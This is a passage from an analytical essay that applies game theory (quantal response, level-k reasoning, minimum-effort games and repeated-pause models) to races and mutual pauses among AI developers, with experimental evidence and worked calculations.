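Polborn also finds that, for π up to 1, the best equilibrium is least safe with two developers and gets safer as more join. With many rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is about as bad. For five developers, the formula above gives a risk of 4.5%. But the formula only rules out gains from small changes, and at 4.5% a developer would gain by loosening its restrictions by about half all at once. A new calculation that also rules out gains from large changes raises the figure to 4.7%. At α = 30, where the stronger technology nearly always wins, the safest equilibrium has a risk of 42% with two developers and 38% with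 five, compared with 32% from the formula. In both examples, adding developers still reduces the risk, but by less than the formula suggests.

A later model gives the opposite result. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a working paper by Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, and the race becomes riskier. So modellers haven't settled how the number of developers affects the incentive to cut corners. A separate question, which Nash equilibrium leaves open in both cases, is whether a larger group is less likely to reach the best available equilibrium.

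### The minimum-effort game

The minimum-effort game isolates that question. Each of n developers chooses a restriction level e between 0 and 1. Its benefit is the lowest level anyone chooses, and it pays a cost c for each unit of its own, so its payoff is

(lowest e in the group) − c × (own e).

The cost c is what a developer loses by holding back, as a fraction of what it would gain if the whole group held back equally.

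The minimum-effort game is simpler than Polborn's and has no prize. A developer that undercuts a common level loses 1 − c per unit, so full restriction is always an equilibrium when c is below 1. In Polborn's model, undercutting improves the chance of winning, so levels with a risk below 6.7% were not equilibria. The cost of restraint is also fixed at c in the simpler game, while in Polborn's it depends on how loosely the others restrict their technology and how many of them there are. The simpler game is therefore about whether developers can trust each other to do what they would all prefer, and it leaves out the temptation to win.

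For any c between 0 and 1 and any number of developers n, every common safety level is a Nash equilibrium. A developer that goes above the common level lowers its own payoff by c per unit without raising the minimum, and one that goes below it loses more than it saves.

Quantal response equilibrium gives a much more specific prediction. *Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) shows that this game has exactly one logit equilibrium at each precision. As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium approaches the highest level if nc is below 1 and the lowest if nc is above 1.

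One way to see this uses a potential function, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a developer's own payoff whenever that developer changes its choice. Here it is

V = (lowest e) − c × (sum of everyone's e).

If one developer changes its level, the others' costs stay the same, so V changes by the same amount as that developer's payoff. V is highest when all the levels are equal, because anything above the minimum is wasted. At a common level e, V equals e(1 − nc), which rises with e if nc is below 1 and falls if nc is above 1. The logit equilibrium maximises the expected value of V plus 1/λ times the entropy of the choices, a measure of how spread out they are. As λ rises, the entropy term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the expected value of V to maximise.

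The logit condition itself leads to the same threshold. Let f(e) be how often a developer chooses level e, and F(e) the probability that it chooses a level below e. Raising e slightly helps only if all n − 1 rivals are higher, so

f′(e) = λ f(e) × [(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c].

Adding this up from the bottom of the range to the top gives

f(1) = f(0) + λ(1/n − c).

Among n similar developers, each chooses full restriction more often than no restriction exactly when c is below 1/n. This is because being more careful benefits a developer only when it is the least careful of the group, which happens 1/n of the time.

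A level-1 developer with a uniform anchor does a similar calculation, with random rivals. The chance that all of them are above e is (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, and it raises its own level until this chance has fallen to c, which gives

e = 1 − c^(1/(n−1)).

A level-2 developer expects everyone else to choose this safety level and matches it, and developers at every higher level of reasoning do the same. The next table is a new calculation with c set at 0.25.

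| Average restriction level (average lowest level in the group) | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | any common level | any common level |
| Random choice, λ = 0 | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.50 (0.17) |
| Logit QRE, λ = 10 | 0.78 (0.69) | 0.38 (0.13) |
| Logit QRE, λ = 50 | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Logit limit | 1 | 0 |
| Level 1 and above, uniform anchor | 0.75 | 0.29 |

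Nash equilibrium misses the effects of cost and group size because it assumes that each developer is certain what the others will do. A developer that is certain of the others' minimum matches it, however large the loss from a mistake would be. A developer with any doubt has to consider that aiming one unit too high loses c and aiming one unit too low loses 1 − c. Having more rivals makes it more likely that at least one will choose a lower level, so that aiming high is a mistake.

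Group size affects the quantal response and level-k predictions differently. With c at 0.25, the logit limit drops from full restriction with three developers to none with five, while the level-1 choice falls gradually, from 0.75 with two developers to 0.50 with three, 0.29 with five and 0.14 with ten. These level-1 figures assume that the developer treats its rivals as choosing separately. If it treats them as one person making one random choice, it picks 0.75 regardless of group size. As before, the anchor can override all these results, because if a naive developer is expected to choose a single level of restriction, every higher reasoning level copies that choice.

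The logit result also depends on the kind of noise. *Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) studies the minimum-effort game when each player has independent private information. As that information becomes less important, the range of equilibrium payoffs returns to the full range of the game without it, so the paper concludes that such information alone can't explain which equilibrium people reach. In the logit model, by contrast, random shocks affect each possible effort level separately, so there is always some chance that a rival will choose a very low one.

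*Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) offers at least a partial answer, in this game, to Crawford's objection that QRE requires players to find a fixed point among whole distributions. In its model, each player instead keeps adjusting its choice in the direction that raises its expected payoff, faster where the payoff is steeper, with normally distributed random shocks along the way. If the shocks have standard deviation σ, the choices settle into the logit equilibrium with λ = 2/σ², and the process is stable in every game with a potential function. The model fits developers that adjust their safety practices a little with each model release much better than it fits a decision made once. It also assumes that players respond to the average behaviour of a large population, whereas frontier developers watch a handful of named rivals.

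### Graded restrictions and all-or-nothing ones

Developers might have to choose between a full pause and none, with nothing in between. A developer that expects each rival to pause with probability q gains from pausing if qⁿ⁻¹ is above c. With c at 0.25, it has to be 25% confident in a single rival, but 71% confident in each of four. (If q is exactly at the threshold, the developers are in a mixed Nash equilibrium, with the odd property that pauses become more common as they become more expensive. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out the same perverse effect in the graded game.)

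If each rival pauses with probability 1/2, a developer gains from pausing only if (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ is above c. Level-1 developers with a uniform anchor follow this rule, and so, as in the two-lab race, does the principal branch of the QRE. For five developers, c must be below 0.0625, whereas the logit limit in the graded game only requires c to be below 0.2. At c = 0.1, five developers therefore end up fully restricted in the logit limit if they can tighten their restrictions gradually, but none of them pauses if the choice is all-or-nothing. With two developers, the threshold is 0.5 in both games. The difference arises because noisy developers can move from half to full restriction in small steps, each worthwhile if the others take it too, whereas a full pause requires everyone to switch at once. It would disappear if the developers already trusted each other.

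Polborn's own payoffs give a similar result when developers can only be careful, with a catastrophe risk of 6.7%, or drop all restrictions, with a risk of 50%. With π = 0.1 and α = 3 as before, if all the others are careful, a developer's payoff is about 0.40 higher from being careful than from being reckless, whether there are five developers or six. If anyone else is reckless, the risk is 50% regardless, and a careful developer only gives up its share of the prize.

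If five developers choose at random, any one developer's four rivals are all careful one time in 16, so being careful gains it 0.40/16, or 0.025, on average. Being reckless gains it 0.016 from the cases where at least one rival is reckless, so care is better. With six developers the figures are 0.012 and 0.015, and recklessness is better. Level-k reasoning with a uniform anchor and the principal branch of quantal response equilibrium therefore both predict care with up to five developers and recklessness with six or more. For care to be the better choice, a developer with one rival must be at least 5% confident that the rival will be careful. The confidence it needs in each rival rises to 44% with four rivals, 52% with five and 69% with nine.

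So in the same model, adding developers makes the best equilibrium safer, as Polborn found, but also harder to reach. The switch between five and six developers depends on the numbers chosen, particularly the 50% risk, and on developers having only two options. If two developers can choose any risk, a level-1 developer with a uniform anchor over risks from 0 to 50% chooses a risk of about 9%. Its expected payoff there is −0.2390, compared with −0.2392 at 8% or 10%. Higher-level developers choose the same risk because 9% lies within the range of equilibria. The outcome is somewhat more dangerous than the best equilibrium and far safer than the worst.

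### What people do in minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7. In each round, they earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. In the terms used above, c is 0.5. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 in a group whose minimum was 1 earned only 10 cents.

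| Condition | n × c | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of 14 to 16 | 7 to 8 | Scattered at first, then 72% chose the lowest effort by round 10 |
| The same groups, effort free | 0 | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by round 5 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 1 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 1 | 90% chose the highest effort within seven rounds |

The first three rows fit the logit threshold well, including the lack of a trend at exactly nc = 1. The comparison isn't a clean test of group size, because the people in pairs had already played in the large groups. The values of nc are also extreme, as Goeree and Holt point out, so almost any theory in which cost and group size matter would predict the two large-group conditions correctly.

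Their own experiment varied the cost of effort, c. Six groups of ten students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each student chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own. Three groups had c = 1/4 and three had c = 3/4, so nc was 0.5 or 1.5. The set of Nash equilibria is the same in both cases. First-round choices were centred near the middle of the range and were statistically indistinguishable between the two costs. By the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost groups was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost groups was below it.

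Goeree and Holt fitted the logit model to those last three rounds and got a noise parameter of 7.4 cents, which is a λ of about 8 if efforts range from 0 to 1. They then used the same value to predict new sessions with groups of three. The next table adds a new calculation, the level-1 choice with a uniform anchor.

| Average effort at the end | Observed | Logit QRE | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
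| Two players, c = 1/4 | 159 | 154 | 155 |
| Two players, c = 3/4 | 126 | 126 | 125 |
| Three players, c = 1/10 | stuck at the top (170) | 154 | 151 |
| Three players, c = 1/2 | close to the logit figure | 129 | 128 |

The two models are almost impossible to tell apart on these averages, but the timing separates them. Level-k reasoning describes how people play before they have any experience, and level-1 players would have chosen 155 or 125 in the first round. The real players started in the same place and took about five rounds to separate, which looks more like noisy adjustment. Neither model explains why groups with identical payoffs ended up so far apart. One of the high-cost groups finished at 112 and the other two at 131 and 135, apparently because the first had a worse start and its members grew pessimistic.

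The three-player sessions also suggest that coordination need not break down, as is commonly thought, when a group grows from two to three. At c = 1/10, groups of three easily reached the top effort level. The earlier experiments that found a breakdown used c = 1/2, where the third player raises nc from 1 to 1.5. Each cost had only one three-player session, with 12 people. *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* (Myung and Romero, 2013) confirms experimentally that effort falls as its cost rises, and finds that groups also settle faster when the cost is higher.

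For a decision without precedent, the first round matters most. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008) compared the leading models on first-round choices in five of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's games, three of them minimum games and two based on the group's median effort. A simple model, the equilibrium with the highest payoffs plus random errors, did best overall. It fitted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in seven of ten comparisons. Level-k beat logit QRE and a related model in four comparisons, lost in one and tied in five.

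In the large-group game with costly effort, the most common first choice was 5, although a level-1 player who thinks of the others as independent would choose 1. The payoff-dominant model had a log-likelihood of −187, compared with −208 for random choice and −172 for a perfect fit to the frequencies. None of the other models did noticeably better than random choice. Models in which players treat everyone else as a single person nearly always fitted at least as well as those in which they treat the others as independent. This supports the level-1 developer described above, who ignores group size. People seem to start out hopeful because they don't appreciate how easily one careless member can spoil the outcome for a large group, and they learn this only later. These games can't show how many steps people reason, because players at level 2 and above make the same choices as level-1 players.

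### A pause that needs every developer

A pause in AI development is a weakest-link problem if one developer that carries on can create the whole danger. The outcome then depends on the least careful developer, not the average one, so the first-round evidence is less encouraging than it looks. When effort was free, as it would be if developers lost nothing by pausing, 84% of people chose the highest level in the first round. If each of five developers independently did the same, all five would do so only 42% of the time, and all 15 members of a large group would do so only 7% of the time.

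The logit limit suggests, as a rule of thumb, that five developers should keep to a graded pause if each one's loss from pausing is less than a fifth of its gain when everyone takes part. For ten developers, the threshold is a tenth. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI developers, and they probably disagree about it, because a developer that thinks the danger is small also thinks the gain is small.

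If the danger depended on the typical developer instead of the most careless one, a group could tolerate a few defectors, but it might also get stuck with a weak standard. Van Huyck and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which each member of a nine-person group earned more when the group's median effort was higher and when their own effort was close to it. According to Crawford, nearly every group settled on its first-round median. An industry whose first shared standard is weak might likewise keep it, even if every member would prefer a stronger one.

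Repeated contact changes behavior when there are few players. Pairs who stayed together reached the highest effort, while pairs who changed partners every round, with the same payoffs, did not. Crawford thinks only the fixed pairs chose partly to influence each other's later choices, and that everyone else used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do. The groups of 14 to 16 also stayed together for the whole treatment, but this did not keep their effort high. In a large group, one person's continued high effort doesn't raise the minimum, and the other players couldn't see it because the experimenters announced only the lowest effort. Two leading developers might therefore build up a pause by example, but a dozen would need something more, leaving aside how long a pause could last.

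Enforcement is the obvious candidate, and the methods disagree about how much is enough. Suppose a regulator charges each developer a penalty φ for each unit by which it falls short of full restriction. The payoff becomes

(lowest e) − (c − φ) × (own e) − φ,

so the penalty works by lowering the effective cost of restraint from c to c − φ. With five developers and c = 0.25, full restriction is a Nash equilibrium without any penalty, and becomes the only equilibrium once φ exceeds 0.25. In the logit limit, any φ above 0.05 is enough, since 5 × 0.20 is exactly 1. Level-1 developers with a uniform anchor barely respond to a penalty of that size. They move from 0.29 to 0.33, and even φ = 0.20 only gets them to 0.53. A regulator that relied on the logit result would set the penalty at a fifth of what developers with shallow reasoning would need.

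A regulator could also choose who takes part. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016), in *Bidding with money or action plans*, compare two ways of allocating places in a minimum-effort game: people either bid money for a place or propose an effort level, with places going to the highest proposals. The second method is like licensing the developers that promise the most restraint. If the regulator can enforce those promises, no developer has to guess what the others will do. If it can't, the promises aren't binding, and a developer that doubts even one of the others faces the same problem as in the original game.

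## Mutual pauses that must last over time

In the races covered so far, each developer chooses once or settles on one policy for the whole race. But any developer can end a mutual pause on any day, so the pause lasts only if they all keep preferring it and no accident or suspicion breaks it.

### Pacing a race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, addresses this problem with a model of two firms. Its safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. If the firms pause while capability is above the threshold, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

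A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is larger than β, so its own progress helps it more than its rival's progress hurts it.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, tied firms on the threshold move along it together at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the follower goes at full speed and the leader decides when to pause and let the follower catch up. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard H, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

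| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| H below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is one, and no equilibrium has tied firms pace along the threshold forever |
| H between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| H above (1 − g)α | Pacing is one, racing is not |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold, not to how these came about. The lower bound is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If H is smaller than that, racing is better even for the pair. The upper bound is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two bounds, both firms would prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

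In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the bounds are 0.5 and 1, and H is 0.9. Per unit of current profit, pacing together from a tie is worth 0.40 and racing together is worth 0.345. If a leader paces until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but that is enough to sustain the racing equilibrium.

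Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If g were 0.9 in the example, the bounds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, there are always some hazards at which racing remains an equilibrium, however close safety progress comes to full speed.

Nobody appears to have solved this model with noisy choices. Solving it that way would be hard, because each firm picks a speed at every instant and its best choice depends on capabilities and the threshold. Firms lose little by slowing down in the example, which suggests that noise could matter a good deal, but the example doesn't show which pattern noise would favour.

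### Hidden progress and untrusted rivals

Firms can also build models internally long before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L during which new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival paces builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it can't remove the lead.

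At intermediate hazards, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. In a new calculation from the paper's formulas, with the same α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, the longest workable lag is 0.61 of the model's time units at a constant hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper bound, but it fails at every lag, however short, if the hazard is below the lower bound. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

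A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good, and the rival learns of it after a random delay. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any other equilibrium.

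The trust required can be small. Under the paper's formulas, with its illustrative parameter values and an average delay of two time units, the boundaries are an 8.7% and a 17.4% chance that the rival is rational. If that chance is 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4% of the time. These figures are low because stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times.

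Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Suppose the chance that a rival is rational is 8.3%. If the average delay in hearing that the other firm has stopped falls below about 2.3, each firm would rather keep racing until it hears this, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

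This is the closest published treatment I found of doubts about rationality in an AI race, but it does not use quantal response. A crazy type never stops, however much it loses by going on, whereas a firm under quantal response is less likely to make a mistake the more it would lose by it. The crazy type is more like a level-0 player that always races.

### A pause that one slip can end

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that remember the past. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, they can sustain permanent pacing whenever it is worth at least as much as racing. They do this with a grim trigger, under which each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever after either one departs. Nobody departs by mistake in that model, so the firms never have to carry out the threat.

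A simpler repeated game shows how mistakes affect a pause. Its payoffs are invented for illustration, and all the results are new calculations. Two labs each earn 1 per period while both pause. A lab that breaks the pause earns 1.5 in that period, and from then on both labs race and each earn 0.5 per period. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the discount factor δ.

Without mistakes, keeping the pause is worth 1/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 1.5 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

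Now suppose that each lab slips with probability ε per period, perhaps because a team starts a training run it had no permission for. The pause survives a period with probability (1 − ε)². As a simplification, ignore a slip's effect on payoffs in the period when it happens, so that it matters only by ending the pause. Compared with racing from the start, a pause earns 0.5 extra per period for as long as it lasts, which adds up to 0.5/[1 − δ(1 − ε)²]. Breaking the pause earns 1 extra, once. The gain from pausing is therefore

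G = 0.5/[1 − δ(1 − ε)²] − 1,

which is zero or more when δ(1 − ε)² is at least 0.5.

Rare slips have little effect, since ε = 5% raises the required δ only from 0.50 to 0.55. But once ε is above about 29%, (1 − ε)² is below 0.5 and no amount of patience can sustain the pause. With five labs and the same payoffs, the limit is about 13%, because a slip by any one lab can end the pause.

### Slips that become more likely as the pause weakens

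A fixed slip rate suits pure accidents. In quantal response, labs slip more often when they have less to lose, and they have less to lose when they expect more slips. The logit rule makes the slip rate

ε = 1 / [1 + exp(λG)],

where G itself depends on ε. To find a self-consistent rate at δ = 0.9, start by assuming no slips, calculate the gain and the slip rate it implies, and repeat with that rate.

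| Step | Gain, λ = 2 | Slip rate, λ = 2 | Gain, λ = 1 | Slip rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.034% | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.97 | 0.036% | 2.79 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 3.97 | 0.036% | 1.48 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 3.97 | 0.036% | 0.24 | 44.0% |
| 5 | 3.97 | 0.036% | −0.30 | 57.5% |
| 6 | 3.97 | 0.036% | −0.40 | 59.9% |
| Limit | 3.97 | 0.036% | −0.42 | 60.3% |

With λ = 2, the pause holds, and slips occur about 0.04% of the time. With λ = 1, even a slip rate of 1.8% removes almost a third of the gain from pausing, which triples the slip rate, and this feedback continues until breaking the pause is the better choice. The model has no other solution at λ = 1.

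The low-slip solution appears when λ reaches about 1.42, with a slip rate of about 1.2%. At the same δ, a pause could survive accidents at a fixed rate of up to 25%. A regulator that observed slips of 3% or 4% per period would therefore need to know their cause. The pause would be safe if the slips were accidents, but it would probably be about to collapse if they came from wavering labs.

Even at λ = 2, whether the pause holds depends on what the labs expect at the start. If they expect slips more than about 6.6% of the time, the same steps lead to a slip rate of 72%. The principal branch leads to a broken pause here at every discount factor, because it starts with each lab breaking the pause half the time, and even a perfectly patient lab loses by pausing against such a rival. In the two-lab race with fixed policies, by contrast, the branch could end at safety if the private risk was high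 enough.

Forgiving slips doesn't make the pause last. If the labs race for ten periods after a slip and then pause again, each slip lowers their payoffs less, but so does breaking the pause on purpose, and at λ = 2 the solution in which slips are rare disappears.

### Noise at every stage

The calculation above simplifies by ignoring how a slip affects current payoffs and assuming that labs race without error once the pause has ended. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, give the full method for games played in stages, called agent quantal response equilibrium (agent QRE). It treats each player as a series of agents, one for each point where the player might have to choose. Each agent chooses noisily and correctly anticipates the noise in every later choice, including those made by the same player's other agents.

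Applying agent QRE to the pause requires one more payoff. Suppose a lab that pauses while its rival breaks the pause earns 0 in that period. Breaking it then adds 0.5 to a lab's current payoff whatever the rival does. Let x be the probability that a lab pauses by mistake after the agreement has ended. That costs 0.5, so x = 1/(1 + exp(0.5λ)), or 27% at λ = 2. Let q be the probability that it pauses while the agreement stands. Being in the agreement instead of the race is worth

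V = 0.5(q − x) / (1 − 0.9q²),

and the gain from pausing today is 0.9qV − 0.5.

At λ = 2 the low-slip solution no longer exists. If the labs start by expecting no slips, the gain is 2.79 instead of 4 and the first slip rate is 0.4%. The rate then rises until each lab breaks the pause 73% of the time, exactly as often as it would choose to race without an agreement. The pause lasts only if λ is at least about 2.05, where slips happen about 1.1% of the time. At λ = 2.2 they happen 0.26% of the time. The shortcuts made the pause look more stable than it is, partly because labs sometimes hold back by accident in the race after a breakdown, which makes that race less harmful to them and weakens the threat of racing.

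The λ needed for a lasting pause also depends on how often the labs decide. Suppose each period in the simplified version with δ = 0.9 is a year. If the labs instead reconsider every month, with monthly payoffs a twelfth as large, the required λ rises from 1.42 to 1.80 because they have twelve times as many chances to slip. Under Nash equilibrium, more frequent decisions would make the pause easier to sustain, since the labs would catch cheating sooner. McKelvey and Palfrey show that agent QRE can give different predictions for games that differ only in inessential ways, and that these differences match some experimental findings. For a continuous-time model such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an analyst would have to decide how often a firm makes a new choice, which the published payoffs don't determine.

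Agent QRE can also select among equilibria. *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) describes how to follow a path of agent QREs to its limit. Any limit is a sequential equilibrium, meaning every choice is optimal given reasonable beliefs, even after unexpected moves. McKelvey and Palfrey find that the logit version selects a single sequential equilibrium in almost every game. But their theory covers games of finite length, and an open-ended pause has no last period.

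The method assumes that all players are equally precise. Rampal and Stragliotto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, extend it to players who differ in skill, are unsure of each other's skill, and revise their beliefs as they play. This extension would suit a long pause, in which each lab has time to learn how reliable the other is.

### What a naive rival does after a breach

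Level-k predictions for the pause depend on whether the level-0 lab retaliates. If it tosses a coin every period, a level-1 lab can't affect its rival's later choices, so it races, and so does every higher level. If the level-0 lab always pauses, a level-1 lab can earn 1.5 in every period by racing, so it breaks the pause at once, and higher levels do too. By contrast, in the one-shot race with two equilibria, expecting a level-0 rival to be careful made every higher level careful. The pause holds only if the level-0 lab pauses until someone races and then races itself. Labs at level 1 and above then do the same whenever δ is at least 0.5.

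In a game with several stages, players can also learn about each other's levels, and in the version of the cognitive hierarchy Lin uses, they do so after every move. If level-0 players choose by coin toss, a level-2 lab that sees its rival pause even once concludes that the rival is choosing at random, because it knows a level-1 lab would race. The rival's past pauses then give the level-2 lab no reason to trust it.

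Lin tested this dynamic version on data from a puzzle in which players see whether the others' faces are dirty and must work out from the others' actions whether their own is. It fit the data significantly better than the original cognitive hierarchy, in which players don't update, and about as well as agent QRE.

### How people learn in games played in stages

*On the beliefs off the path* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) reports an experiment that directly compares the two ways of learning to play such a game. Players moved in turn without knowing each other's preferences. According to *Variable explanations*, the guide to the data, there were four payoff types, and a player's payoff from joining depended on how many others joined. The game has several perfect equilibria, which differ in what players believe after moves that should never happen. Quantal response has a single limit as noise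 vanishes, and level-k has the same single limit as k grows.

The paths to that limit differ, however, so the researchers could estimate which one people took as they gained experience. They took the level-k path, and gradually. People moved from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to equilibrium play, but went back to level 1 after seeing an opponent depart from equilibrium. In the long run, the estimated shares of each rule were:

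| Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 16.6% | 37.9% | 42.6% |

If two players were drawn independently from this mixture, both would be using the equilibrium rule only 18% of the time. The retreat to level 1 is more worrying for a pause, because a lab that sees its rival slip might stop thinking about how the rival will respond. A level-1 lab races if it assumes its rival chooses by coin toss. People in the experiment could recover by playing again, but labs in a pause with a grim trigger could not. However, the experiment was not about pauses, and the players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs may have made them quicker to abandon equilibrium reasoning.

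The closest evidence on the race itself comes from the same team's earlier experiment on perpetual R&D races. Breitmoser and colleagues found that most of their treatments tended towards entrenched leadership, with one firm staying ahead. Their quantal response model, a noisy version of Markov perfect equilibrium, matched the general pattern of behaviour and most of the numbers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly uses the noise-free version of the same equilibrium, so the quantal response model would be a natural way to add noise, once someone has chosen how often the firms decide.

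## What choices reveal about noise and depth of reasoning

Most of the predictions so far depend on how precise developers are, how many steps ahead they think, and how they expect a naive rival to behave. Developers' choices reveal these parameters only if different values lead to different choices. In a simple race they often don't, and then even unlimited data could not determine the parameters.

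### Precision and payoffs come as a product

In the logit formula with two actions, the log-odds of choosing Unsafe equal λ times the payoff gap, which is how much more Unsafe earns than Safe on average. In the two-lab race with a maximum private risk of 0.6, labs with λ = 0.1 choose Unsafe 84% of the time. The log-odds of that share are 1.67, and the gap is 16.7 points. But λ = 1 with a gap of 1.67 points gives the same share, and so does λ = 0.01 with a gap of 167. Data from more races would give a more accurate estimate of the 84% but would not separate λ from the gap.

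Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, so they can calculate the gap from the rival's observed behaviour and then solve for λ. Nobody knows real developers' payoffs that precisely. The next table gives a new calculation for an analyst who knows every payoff in the race except the maximum risk p and has seen labs choose Unsafe 84% of the time. This makes the gap 62.6 − 68p − 53.6p × 0.1585, where 0.1585 is the unrounded share of Safe, and λ is 1.67 divided by the gap.

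| Maximum risk p | Payoff gap | λ that fits | Unsafe share if p then rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0 | 0.030 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 32.0 | 0.052 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 0.100 | 16% |

All three rows fit the data equally well, but a regulator would draw very different conclusions from them. Raising the risk by 0.1 has little effect on racing in the first two rows but nearly ends it in the third, where p crosses the switching point at 0.66.

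The ambiguity is harmless when the analyst knows how the payoffs compare with each other but not what a point is worth to the labs. The product is then enough to predict what happens when the payoffs change in known proportions. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the missing number is one of the payoffs, such as the risk, and the policy changes it.

### How much quantal response can explain

The calculation above also assumes that the noise has the logit shape. Without an assumption like this, we can infer even less from the data. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can then fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and their construction is simple enough to try on the race.

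At a maximum risk of 0.1, suppose both labs choose Safe 90% of the time. Unsafe would earn each of them about 51 points more, so this looks like a clear refutation. Now add a private shock to each lab's payoff from Safe, worth +60 points with probability 0.9 and −540 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, since 0.9 × 60 = 0.1 × 540. Each lab chooses Safe whenever its shock is +60, which is 90% of the time, and each correctly expects this of the other. That is a QRE. (Strictly, the definition needs a smooth distribution, but blurring the two values slightly takes care of that.)

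Requiring the shocks to Safe and Unsafe to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can be correlated. Suppose the shock to Unsafe is uniform between −300 and 300, and the shock to Safe is 60 higher, except that values above 300 wrap round to the bottom of the range. The shock to Safe minus the shock to Unsafe is again +60 nine times in ten and −540 otherwise.

Under assumptions this loose, behaviour in a single AI race reveals nothing about unknown payoffs. Assuming logit noise rules out some behaviour, but not much in a symmetric race with two actions, where one free parameter has to match one observed rate. At p = 0.6, it excludes only Safe rates between 50% and 67.8%, so a good fit in such a race is weak evidence for the model.

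Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey replied in 2005 with a narrower concept, regular QRE, which drops the shocks and restricts the choice probabilities directly. As Haile and colleagues describe it, every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises while the others stay the same, players must choose it more often. Within any game, players must also choose better actions more often than worse ones. This last condition, monotonicity, excludes the 90% Safe example. It also means that changing the shape of the noise can't make the two-policy model fit the 56% Unsafe rate that people showed at 90% risk.

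Haile and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to stop judging QRE by its fit in one game, not as an objection to the model itself, and they offer two tests that compare games. One assumes that the distribution of the shocks stays the same when payoffs change. In a two-action race, this implies that Safe's share can't fall when its expected advantage rises, with that advantage calculated from the rival's behaviour in each game. The test's weakness is that shocks may well grow with the stakes.

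Their other test removes options and relies on the weaker assumption that this doesn't change the shocks to the remaining options. For example, a leading lab might choose whether to release a model, delay it or cancel it, and a rival then reacts. A ban on cancelling shouldn't make the leader less likely to release or less likely to delay. Observing the leader with all three options and with each pair gives nine such restrictions from four situations. The test suits this game because the follower's reply to each move doesn't depend on which other moves the leader could have made. But it would need many comparable leaders, and there are only a handful.

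### Why a simple race hides depth

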